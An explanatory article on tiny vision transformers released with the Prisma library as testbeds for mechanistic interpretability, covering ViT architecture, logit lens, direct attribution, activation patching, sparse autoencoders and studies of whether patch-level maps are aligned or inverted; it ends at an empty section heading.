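# Small toy vision transformers as testbeds for mechanistic interpretability

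## What is a toy vision transformer, and why study one?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes pieces of words. ViTs in practical use have a dozen or more layers and tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. A toy ViT has the same architecture but is much smaller. The ones that the Prisma project released in 2024, for example, have one to four layers. A toy ViT has so few parts that a researcher can hope to explain everything it does, and then use that explanation as a guide to larger networks.

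Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes for a given input), what computation the network performs. People use the term loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses. The narrowest technical one requires a claim about causes, while a broader one includes any exploration of a model's internals. Toy models suit the narrow sense best, because a causal claim is easier to test when the model has few other parts that could explain the result. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the field is "trying to be the biology of AI". Training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that nobody designed to be readable, and researchers have to find out what emerged.

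Most of that work has dealt with language models. On 13 March 2024, Sonia Joseph, a doctoral student at the Mila institute in Montreal, working with Nanda, published *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The post introduced Prisma, an open-source library for interpreting vision models, along with a list of research problems and nine tiny ViTs to work on.

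### How a ViT classifies an image

The architecture comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who applied the standard text transformer to images with as few changes as they could. Suppose the input is a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a patch size of 16 gives a 14 × 14 array, or 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers (three colour channels per pixel). A learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ turns that list into a vector of fixed length $D$, the patch's embedding. The network then puts one extra learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence, which makes 197 tokens, and adds to every token a learned position embedding:

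$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_p^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_p^N\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}$$

At the start of training, the position embeddings contain no information about where a patch sits in two dimensions, so the network has to learn, for example, that token 15 lies directly below token 1.

Each layer $\ell$ then has two steps, attention (MSA, for multi-head self-attention) and a small feed-forward network called an MLP:

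$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. The second term in each equation matters most for interpretability because it makes each step add to its input instead of overwriting it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

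Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens, converts each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and gives that token a weighted mixture of information from the others. A token "attends to" the tokens that get large weights. The MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier takes only the CLS token as input and produces 1,000 numbers called logits, one for each class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The class with the largest logit is the prediction.

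The attention weights of one head form a grid with a row and a column for every token. At patch size 32 there are 49 patches and a CLS token, so the grid is 50 × 50, or 2,500 weights. At patch size 16 the grid is 197 × 197, or 38,809 weights. ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 86 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. At patch size 16 it produces 144 grids per image, with about 5.6 million attention weights in total, which is far too many to inspect by eye.

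### The precedent in language models

Interpretability researchers faced the same problem with text and often began with very small language models. Some of these were attention-only, meaning that their layers had no MLPs, the part of the network that is hardest to describe mathematically. Without MLPs, the model is mostly a chain of matrix products that a researcher can multiply out and inspect.

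The best-known mechanism to come out of this work is the induction head. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, state it as a rule: given a text of the form …, A, B, …, A, predict B. If "Sonia" was followed by "Joseph" earlier in a document, the next "Sonia" should produce "Joseph" again. The mechanism needs two steps:

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position holding B now also carries the information "the token before me was A".
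2. In the second layer, a head at the second A attends to whichever position carries that information, and copies the token there, B, into the prediction.

One layer cannot do this, since B and the second A share no information until the first step has run.

To see the induction head in the weights, Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, then rewrote its weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions. In the first layer, one diagonal stripe dominates and shows each position attending to the one before it. The second layer has a similar stripe that matches the current token against whatever the first head retrieved. Because the rewritten matrices give the attention scores for any input, they describe the model's behaviour completely. Muşat and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified version of the network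 under idealised training conditions, learning stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. Three of those dimensions make up the induction head. When only those three were allowed to change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before.

A result like this would matter little if it held only in the toy model. According to Muşat and colleagues, work in 2022 had traced most of transformers' capacity for in-context learning (picking up a new association from the prompt, with no change to the weights) to induction heads. Researchers still dispute how much of in-context learning these heads explain, but the finding gave them a specific mechanism to look for in large models. Those who propose studying toy ViTs are betting that vision has mechanisms of the same sort.

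### Where vision departs from text

Joseph describes vision interpretability as like language interpretability "but in a fun-house mirror". The vision and language models are both transformers, and many techniques carry over. The reasons that some techniques do not carry over also affect what to expect in a toy ViT.

The first difference is the direction of attention. A language model has a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones, so information flows only forward. A ViT has no mask, so every patch can attend to every other, and it can be unclear which way information is travelling. Because no patch is "earlier" or "previous", the usual definition of an induction head does not apply, and the post leaves open whether vision has an analogue.

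ViT classifiers also have a different task. A language model predicts the next token at every position, whereas a ViT makes one prediction for the whole image, from the CLS token. Training therefore doesn't require the residual stream at a patch position to represent a class, only to carry information that later layers can use. As a result, reading predictions off intermediate activations is better justified in a language model than at an image patch.

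Images also lack a fixed vocabulary. A language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and researchers can describe a component by the tokens it promotes. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but they are poorly suited to describing anything smaller than a whole object.

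The post adds two practical complications. The first is patch size, a setting with no counterpart in text. Smaller patches improve accuracy, but compute grows with the square of the number of patches. The second is that ViT families differ in their training objectives. They include plain classifiers, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINO (trained on images without labels). Whether the objective changes the mechanisms is an open question, so a circuit found in a toy classifier may be of little help in understanding CLIP.

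### ViT Mice

Before the 2024 post, Joseph proposed the toy models in *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, an early description of the software package. Joseph called them "ViT Mice" because biologists study mice, which are small, in the hope of learning about larger animals. The plan was to train "toy data mice" on controlled synthetic images, so that a researcher could isolate one behaviour, and "in-the-wild mice" on natural photographs, as with models in production. The 2024 post compares the released models to gelu-1l, a one-layer toy language model in TransformerLens, the text interpretability library from which Prisma grew.

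Several of the post's open problems call for models of this size. An entry-level one is to find canonical circuits in the one- to four-layer ViTs, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. A harder one is to identify the full circuit for a simple dataset such as MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits. Another is to determine whether a ViT trained on dSprites, a set of procedurally generated two-dimensional shapes in which six factors, including shape, size and position, vary independently, also keeps those factors separate internally. The most advanced is to determine whether ViTs go through phase transitions during training, which are sudden changes like the drop in loss that accompanies the formation of induction heads in text models. Praneet Suresh, one of Prisma's main contributors, had found that these transitions are convenient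 to detect in models that learn to reconstruct images, because one can watch the reconstruction change.

Toy models were only one part of the programme, however. Many of the other problems concern full-size classifiers or CLIP, and the Prisma roadmap lists tasks for supporting more models, creating datasets and improving the code, but none for toy models.

Yash Vadi trained the first sixteen toy models, eight on ImageNet and eight on dSprites. The ninth ImageNet model has larger patches because Prisma's interactive viewer could draw a 50 × 50 attention grid in a web browser but not a 197 × 197 one. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the later paper on the toolkit, reports the ninth model's scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has the highest logit, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it has one of the five highest.

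| ImageNet model | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, attention + MLP | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 2 layers, attention + MLP | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 3 layers, attention + MLP | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 4 layers, attention + MLP | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 layer, attention-only | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 2 layers, attention-only | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 3 layers, attention-only | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 layers, attention-only | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 3 layers, patch size 32 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

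(The release labels the one- to four-layer models "tiny", "base", "small" and "medium", in that order. "Base" here means two layers and has nothing to do with the 12-layer ViT-Base.)

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.001, so even the weakest of these models has learned a good deal about photographs. They are still poor classifiers. The best classifies a third of images correctly, while the largest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, trained on far more data, reached 88.55%. A toy model this inaccurate cannot contain a complete mechanism for recognising most classes, so anyone who finds a circuit in it should check which images the model classifies correctly.

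Each added layer raises top-1 accuracy by five to seven points in models with MLPs, but attention-only models barely improve beyond two layers. This may be because attention mostly mixes and reweights linear functions of the patches, while distinguishing a thousand kinds of object takes non-linear features that the MLPs supply. The two-layer attention-only model is therefore a practical choice for someone who wants to write out the mathematics, since it performs almost as well as the four-layer one with half the layers.

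On dSprites the task was to say which of three shapes an image contains, so chance is about 0.33.

| Layers | Attention + MLP | Attention-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

When the task is classifying shapes in clean synthetic images, adding layers raises the accuracy of attention-only models from 0.459 to 0.991, so their ceiling on ImageNet is not a general limit on networks without MLPs. In models with MLPs, adding a second layer raises accuracy from 0.535 to 0.996, so something that layer makes possible must account for nearly all of the skill. The same pattern made two-layer language models useful for finding induction heads. The four-layer attention-only model may be the better candidate for a full mathematical description, since it solves the task and has no MLPs to explain. However, this task is very different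 from anything a working vision model does.

The release includes checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished networks. The package description includes a request for frequent checkpoints from contributors, and the patch-size-32 ImageNet model has fifty. For the dSprites models, each file's number shows how many training samples the network had processed, according to their Prisma page. A researcher could use the checkpoints to see when the two-layer dSprites model learns its task and whether it does so suddenly.

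The early description listed some of the toy models as future work, including ImageNet models of one to five layers trained to reconstruct images and the smallest possible dSprites models that can recognise size or position.

### The argument under the post

Readers of the post disagreed about whether vision deserved the effort. One commenter called work across many domains a reasonable "research diversification bet" but objected to the word "crucial", because mechanistic interpretability had not yet proved useful in any domain, including language. The commenter saw basic technical feasibility as the main obstacle. They thought vision would need attention eventually and that a quick check for special difficulties made sense, but they saw little reason to expect that methods that solve the problem for language would fail on images.

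Joseph mostly agreed, and said the criticism might change how the project was presented in future. Another participant defended the work, arguing that interpretability aims to demystify models and had already explained in-context learning. Two replies were sceptical, though one allowed that induction heads seem to be a big part of the explanation, with its writer admitting to being confused about both induction heads and in-context learning. Someone also argued that if the field hopes one day to detect misalignment in very powerful systems, it should be able to beat existing methods on some analogous problem now, at least in a test bed.

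The objection is stronger for toy models. A classifier that is wrong two times in three has no practical use, so a finding about one has value only if it leads to something in a model that people use. Opinion on the wider field has since changed. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers gave up hope of a single master technique and how excitement later returned.

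A second argument for images came from a commenter who reasoned that an image model is far smaller than a language model that does something comparably impressive. This leaves "a smaller gap" between the smallest toys and the models researchers want to understand. The sizes of ViTs lend this some support, since ViT-Base has only three times as many layers as the deepest mouse. The commenter added that for some image models the correct output is known exactly. For example, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, should return its input. With text, no one knows what the ideal logits are, so researchers can judge a component's effect only roughly. Another reason was a suspicion that language is misleadingly easy to read. Researchers look for circuits that match concepts they already have words for, and may miss useful ones that have no name. Images come with fewer ready-made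 concepts, so studying them might teach the field to handle unnamed circuits.

Joseph took this last thought further, suggesting that vision might be the more general case and language the special one, as abstract algebra is more general than school algebra. Language has already divided perception into human categories, whereas a model trained on other kinds of data might divide it quite differently. Joseph called these ideas intuitions that still needed formalising, but held to the conclusion in a late-2024 follow-up, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, describing himself or herself as "pretty bearish" on putting language models ahead of other modalities.

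The case for images fits the released mice imperfectly, because all seventeen are classifiers. Its author had generative models and autoencoders in mind, and said that in classification, as in language modelling, the optimal logits are unknown. Reconstruction mice would have the advantage of a known correct output, but they were still on the to-do list.

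## How does Prisma take a vision transformer apart, and what did its 2025 paper find?

A ViT normally returns 1,000 logits and discards its intermediate activations. Prisma wraps the network in HookedViT, which Joseph adapted from TransformerLens to give researchers access to those activations. A hook is a short function that a researcher attaches to a point in the network, such as the output of one attention head. When a forward pass (one run of the network on one input) reaches that point, the function receives the activation. It can save a copy or return different numbers, which the later layers then use instead.

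At its release, HookedViT worked with standard ViT classifiers, a small version of CLIP, a video transformer and the toy models, so a researcher could try an experiment on a toy model and then repeat it on a larger one. However, the demonstrations in the 2024 post use a full-size classifier, not the toy models.

### The logit lens, patch by patch

The classifier at the end of a ViT is a matrix $W_U$ that turns the final CLS vector into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to other vectors. For token $i$ after layer $\ell$, leaving out a constant bias:

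$$\text{lens}_\ell^i = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_\ell^i)$$

This requires no retraining. The result is what the network would output if it skipped all layers after $\ell$ and used patch $i$ in place of the CLS token.

Joseph displayed the top class of each patch as an emoji. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat came out as "cat" and those on the toilet as "toilet", so the emojis roughly traced the two objects. Other predictions were wrong, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple and "abaya", a loose robe, for children playing with a lion. Joseph attributed the "abaya" error partly to having only 1,000 classes to describe everything.

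The tracing is surprising because the training loss depends only on the CLS prediction. It probably happens because each layer applies the same weights to every token, so the operations that make the CLS vector usable by the classifier have a similar effect on patch vectors.

Other work on full-size models supports the idea that patches carry information about objects. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's output by image location and got a segmenter that beat earlier zero-shot methods based on CLIP. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) that judges whether two patches belong to the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time, starting from the middle layers. The effect appeared in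 DINO, CLIP and ImageNet classifiers but was largely absent in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, so the training objective seems to matter. However, a probe can find information that the network never uses.

The lens's predictions are harder to trust when compared across layers. In Joseph's example, the lens already predicted an animal, a dog, just before block 9, but "cat" first appeared just before block 10. This sequence may not mean that the network identifies an animal first and the kind of animal later. When a commenter remarked on how badly the lens did in earlier layers, Joseph replied that the layers may not have "aligned basis vectors" and that the results "may be misleading". The direction that corresponds to "cat" in the classifier may stand for something else in layer 3, or for nothing. Joseph suggested checking the results with the tuned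 lens, which trains a separate probe for each layer.

A tuned lens would still translate every activation into ImageNet classes. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using an image generator to decode activations into pictures. In a 48-layer CLIP encoder, the pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30, whereas earlier work on text encoders had obtained meaningful pictures from layer 0. So early vision layers may be hard to interpret even when the output isn't limited to class labels.

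### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution relies on the residual stream being a sum. Let $\mathbf{w}_k$ be the row of $W_U$ for class $k$, $\mathbf{a}_{\ell,h}$ the vector that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the CLS token, and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ the vector that the layer's MLP adds. Ignoring layer normalisation and the bias,

$$\text{logit}_k = \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{z}_0^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell}\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{m}_\ell$$

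Each term is the amount by which that component raised or lowered the logit. Differences between classes are usually more informative, because a component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction. In Joseph's demonstration, the network began to separate "tabby" and "collie" from "banana" at the eighth layer.

Gandelsman and colleagues used the same decomposition on CLIP and tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images. Replacing all the MLPs' direct contributions together lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smallest of three models, and by less in the other two. Almost all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

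A ViT may still need its MLPs, because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the output, not what it supplies to later components. The four-layer toy classifier with MLPs is about twice as accurate as the one without, and much of that advantage could come from MLPs preparing information that later attention heads copy.

An attention grid shows which patches a head attends to. Joseph found the first layer's heads "extremely geometric" and named three of them the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. The network had to learn the two-dimensional layout behind these patterns during training. The names come from an initial visual inspection, and nobody had yet removed the Corner Head to see how that affects the network.

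### Swapping activations between images

The logit lens and attribution only read activations. Activation patching changes them, so it can test whether an activation causes a difference in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that, for images, would go as follows:

1. Run the network on a source image and save the activation of interest, $h$.
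2. Run it on a destination image and note the logits.
3. Run it on the destination image again, but overwrite $h$ with the saved value.

The effect on class $k$ is the change in its logit:

$$\Delta_k = f_k\big(x_{\text{dest}};\, h \leftarrow h(x_{\text{source}})\big) - f_k(x_{\text{dest}})$$

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Suppose a "clean" image produces the behaviour under study and a "corrupted" one doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. If the prediction requires both an ear detector and a snout detector, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the prediction. If either detector is enough, restoring one recovers the prediction and breaking one has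 no effect. Some language models also have backup heads that take over part of a disabled head's job, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is.

Joseph's best-known demonstration used an image of a cat and a dog. Patching the CLS token's entry in a single attention head (layer 11, head 4) changed the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". That entry is the mixture of information the head gathers for the CLS token, and the attention grid showed that this information came from patches on the cat's ears and face.

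This is good evidence that the head influences the choice on that image, but much weaker evidence about how the network tells cats from dogs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late activation already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the source run, so patching it can change the answer without showing where the relevant computation happened. An image containing both animals may also be close to a tie, so that a small change would be enough to switch the answer. Joseph lists as open problems whether the head has the same effect on other images and what the full cat–dog circuit is.

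### Why attention-only toys are easier

In a large network, these techniques give partial answers about particular images. In a one-layer attention-only model, a researcher can write out the whole computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this for language models, and the same algebra works for a ViT. Ignoring layer normalisation again, the CLS logits are

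$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathbf{z}_0^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^h\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h\big)\,\mathbf{z}_0^i$$

Here $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$ in head $h$ (with $i=0$ for the CLS token itself), and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The product in brackets is a fixed linear map from a patch's vector to 1,000 logits, so only the attention weights and the patch vectors change from image to image.

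The ViT case is in some ways simpler than the language one. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so the first term, the direct path, is just a constant preference for some classes over others. For the same reason, the CLS token always "asks" for the same thing. Each head scores a patch by taking the dot product of its vector with one fixed vector $\mathbf{u}^h$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

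$$\alpha_i^h = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}^h\cdot\mathbf{z}_0^i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{u}^h\cdot\mathbf{z}_0^j)}$$

So we can describe everything a head contributes to the prediction with one vector, which determines which patches count, and one matrix, which determines how those patches affect the prediction.

This example uses invented numbers, one head and two classes. The third column is the output of the fixed map, and the last column is that output multiplied by the weight.

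| Source | Attention weight | Map's output (cat, dog) | Contribution (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear patch | 0.5 | 4, 1 | 2.0, 0.5 |
| Snout patch | 0.3 | 1, 5 | 0.3, 1.5 |
| Grass patch | 0.1 | 1, 2 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| CLS token | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Direct path | – | – | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.8, 2.4 |

The model predicts "cat" by a margin of 0.4. The ear patch favours cat by 1.5 and the snout patch favours dog by 1.2. Swapping the attention weights of those two patches, with everything else unchanged, brings the totals to 2.2 for cat and 3.2 for dog. The prediction flips even though every patch still maps to the same logits. In a real one-layer model, a researcher could trace a flip like this back to the pixels.

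The map is also small enough to look at. A 16 × 16 colour patch is only 768 numbers, so a table from pixels to 1,000 classes has 768,000 entries per head, and each class's row is itself a 16 × 16 picture. Elhage and colleagues note that the equivalent table for a language model with 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries per head. The vision table's columns are pixel values rather than words, however, so a row may be hard to describe even though it is easy to draw. Elhage and colleagues say they understand their one-layer models as one might understand "a giant linear regression", in that no part of the algorithm is mysterious but there is too much of it to hold in one's head.

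A second layer complicates this because the CLS token has already gathered information from the image, so its query now varies between images. Each patch's vector also includes information from other patches. Heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, which makes induction heads possible in text models. With the attention weights fixed, the logits still expand into a sum of paths, but there are many more paths. The expansion no longer works if the model has MLPs, because they are non-linear, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

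*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes a similarly simple text model, with one layer and two heads, that performs perfectly on a task where it must work out which of two people receives something. One head adds up evidence, while the other contrasts the candidates.

### The 2025 paper and its sparse autoencoders

By 2025, Prisma had grown well beyond toy models, with support for more than 75 vision and video transformers and more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) (Joseph et al., 2025). Joseph et al. offer the toy models for testing hypotheses before scaling up, but both of their main findings concern SAEs on full-size models.

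An SAE is a second, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary. The motivation is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a dictionary with many more entries may separate them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, a companion paper, write the reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

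$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{n}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{n}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is active and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so most of the $f_j$ should be zero for any given token. The average number that aren't is the SAE's L0. A low L0 is part of the appeal, since a person can inspect twenty active features but not a thousand.

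The first finding is that vision SAEs have a much higher L0, the average number of features active at once, than language-model SAEs. In CLIP, about 500 or more features are active on each patch, compared with 12 to 74 on each token in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Even if 500 features are only a small part of the dictionary, they are hardly a shorter description than the original token vector, which has 768 numbers in the base-size CLIP model.

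In the companion paper, Joseph and colleagues found that L0 is higher for patches near the centre of the image in every layer, and they suggest that those patches contain more information. Information content could also help explain the gap between vision and language, since a text token is one choice from about 50,000, while a 32 × 32 colour patch is 3,072 numbers that may show an edge, a texture and parts of two objects at once. The CLS token's L0 is close to a language model's in early layers and rises around layers 6 and 7, as the token collects information from the patches. L0 also depends on how strongly training penalises activity, so some of the gap could come from how the SAEs were trained.

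Features with high L0 can still be useful. Joseph and colleagues sampled 12,000 features from layer 11 of CLIP and found 1,322 whose strength they could change to reliably shift the output towards particular concepts. Using features, they could steer towards about 550 concepts from a vocabulary of 5,000, compared with about 50 using individual neurons. Suppressing selected features also made CLIP harder to fool with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" across a picture of something else.

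The second finding is that inserting an SAE's reconstruction into the network sometimes lowers the loss. The test, a form of patching, replaces a layer's activation with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, runs the remaining layers, and measures the loss. Joseph et al. report that patching layer 11 of CLIP lowered the loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578. One would expect a slight increase instead, since a reconstruction leaves something out.

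That change is very small. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so uniform guessing over 1,000 classes gives $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$. Replacing the activation with zeros gives about the same figure. CLIP's loss was already close to that level before the SAE was inserted, and the reconstruction moved it from 0.146 below to 0.150 below. Both losses correspond to a typical probability of 0.116% for the correct class, after rounding. The authors don't explain the near-uniform baseline, and not all the models in the paper share it, since DINO's baseline loss is 1.885. Until someone explains that baseline, the drop in CLIP's loss is weak evidence that SAEs remove noise or otherwise improve the model.

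The evidence that deliberate edits can help is stronger. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering the CLS token with SAE features raised a large CLIP model's top-1 accuracy on all three datasets it was tested on, though by less than in a smaller model. But steering changes the activation on purpose, unlike reconstruction, which is meant to preserve it.

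## What have small vision transformers revealed so far?

I found no published circuit analysis of Prisma's toy models, though one may exist. In 2024, Joseph listed finding circuits in the one- to four-layer ImageNet toy models as an open problem, and it seems to remain open. The dSprites toy models were meant for studying training dynamics, according to *dSprites base AttentionOnly*, Prisma's page for one of them. I found no results from that study either.

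The closest work uses other small models, or full-size models on very simple images. Much of it bears on how much a researcher can conclude from what a patch's activations seem to contain, a problem that anyone studying toy vision transformers would soon face.

### Does a patch have to be readable?

The patch-level logit lens applies the classifier to patch tokens, and the maps Joseph made with it roughly traced the objects in a photograph. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) asked whether a ViT has to behave this way. For each image, they averaged the correct class's score over the object's patches and over the background patches. They call a model aligned if the object has the higher average in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it does in fewer than a third, and "unexplainable" in between.

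Of 25 full-size classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Accuracy doesn't account for the difference. ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 are the same size and have similar accuracy (88.3% and 90.6% on the test images), but the object outscored the background in 98.4% of images for ViT-S/16 and in 1.4% for DeiT-S/16. All 41 full-size models trained to match images with captions, including CLIP, were inverted.

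All these models apply the same layer weights to the CLS token and the patches, so weight sharing can't fully explain why Joseph's patches traced the cat.

### One classifier, three maps

To find out whether an inverted map is a sign of a defect, Schaffer and colleagues built a one-layer transformer by hand for a very simple task. An "image" is a row of $N$ numbers, each of which serves as a patch. One position, chosen at random, holds an object, whose value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for class $i$. All the other positions hold background noise with mean zero. The best possible classifier is

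$$p(i\mid\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(\log\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\psi_{i,n}} + \beta_i\Big)$$

$e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ is, up to a constant, how many times more likely the value at position $n$ is if it came from an object of class $i$ than if it came from the background. The classifier sums this evidence over all positions because the object could be at any of them. The constant $\beta_i$ corrects for how common and how variable the class is.

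The transformer computes this in three steps:

1. The embedding turns each patch into a list that starts with a 1, followed by the evidence $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ for each class. The CLS token starts as a 1 followed by zeros.
2. Every token attends equally to every token. The value matrix rescales the result, so that each token receives $\alpha$ times the sum of all the embeddings, where $\alpha$ is a number the designer can choose.
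3. The CLS token's entry for class $i$ is now $\alpha v_i$, where $v_i$ is the total evidence for the class. The classifier head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$.

The $\alpha$ cancels, so the predictions are optimal and exactly the same whichever value the designer picked. A patch, however, still has its own evidence in the residual stream, and nothing has multiplied that by $\alpha$. When the head divides by $\alpha$, the patch's score for class $i$ becomes

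$$S_{i,n} = \log\Big(\frac{e^{\psi_{i,n}}}{\alpha} + v_i\Big) + \beta_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has three patches. The object's patch provides evidence of 8 for the correct class and the two background patches provide 1 each, for a total of 10. With $\beta_i = 0$, the scores are:

| $\alpha$ | Object patch | Each background patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
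| −1 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The map is aligned in the first row, inverted in the second and almost flat in the third. Schaffer and colleagues proved that, on average, the map is aligned for any positive $\alpha$ and inverted for any $\alpha$ of −1 or below, and that it flattens as $\alpha$ grows in either direction. The logits are identical, so any training loss computed from them is the same for every version.

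So a high "cat" score on a background patch needn't mean that the network uses the background as evidence for a cat. In the second row, the network relies mostly on the object's patch, which has the lowest score. The attention grid doesn't show this either, because every weight in it is $1/(N+1)$ and the object stands out only in what the patches contain.

Direct attribution does better here. Before the logarithm, the object contributes 8 of the CLS token's total of 10 and each background patch contributes 1, for every $\alpha$. This may be why Gandelsman and colleagues got a good segmenter from CLIP by splitting its output by location, even though CLIP's patches are inverted when decoded directly.

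The construction's embedding is highly non-linear and does most of the computation, whereas a real ViT embeds patches with a single matrix. The construction also needs at least one more dimension than there are classes, but ViT-Base has 768 dimensions for 1,000 ImageNet classes. The logarithm in the head is unusual too, but Schaffer and colleagues showed that removing it changes only the exact probabilities, not the predicted class or the three kinds of map. The biggest limitation is that the weights were chosen by hand rather than learned, so the proof shows that all three solutions exist but not which one training would find.

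### What training finds

Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small ViTs on synthetic images. The networks had 12 layers, more than Prisma's toys, but were only 24 dimensions wide, with three heads per layer. Each image was 20 × 20 pixels, divided into 100 patches of 2 × 2. It contained an object, an 8 × 8 block of coloured noise at a random location, and each of the 10 or 20 object classes had its own average pattern. The rest of the image was noise unrelated to the class.

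The main variable was how strongly the object varied compared with the background. With three noise patterns, three random seeds and other settings, the design came to 198 classifiers, each trained on more than 61 million freshly generated images. Another 243 models were trained to match each image with a vector that stood in for a caption, and 232 of them trained successfully.

| Background noise | Classifiers tend to be | Image–caption models tend to be |
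|---|---|---|
| Much stronger than the object | Aligned | Inverted |
| About equal | Unexplainable | Aligned |
| Much weaker than the object | Inverted | Inverted |

These are only tendencies. In one image–caption setting, training on identical data with three different seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Some classifiers were aligned for certain classes and inverted for others, and averaging over all images can hide this. Almost all the classifiers came close to 100% accuracy in the conditions where the maps were clearest, so the odd maps were not a result of poor training. The image–caption trend also held in six-layer models.

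The logit lens therefore needs to be checked on each model, even when two models differ only in their random seed. The check is easy when the object's location is known. Prisma's dSprites toy models are obvious ones to check, because a dSprites image is a shape on an empty background. That resembles the weak-noise condition, so their patch maps may well be inverted, although an empty background is more extreme than anything in the experiment.

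### Information that is present and information that is used

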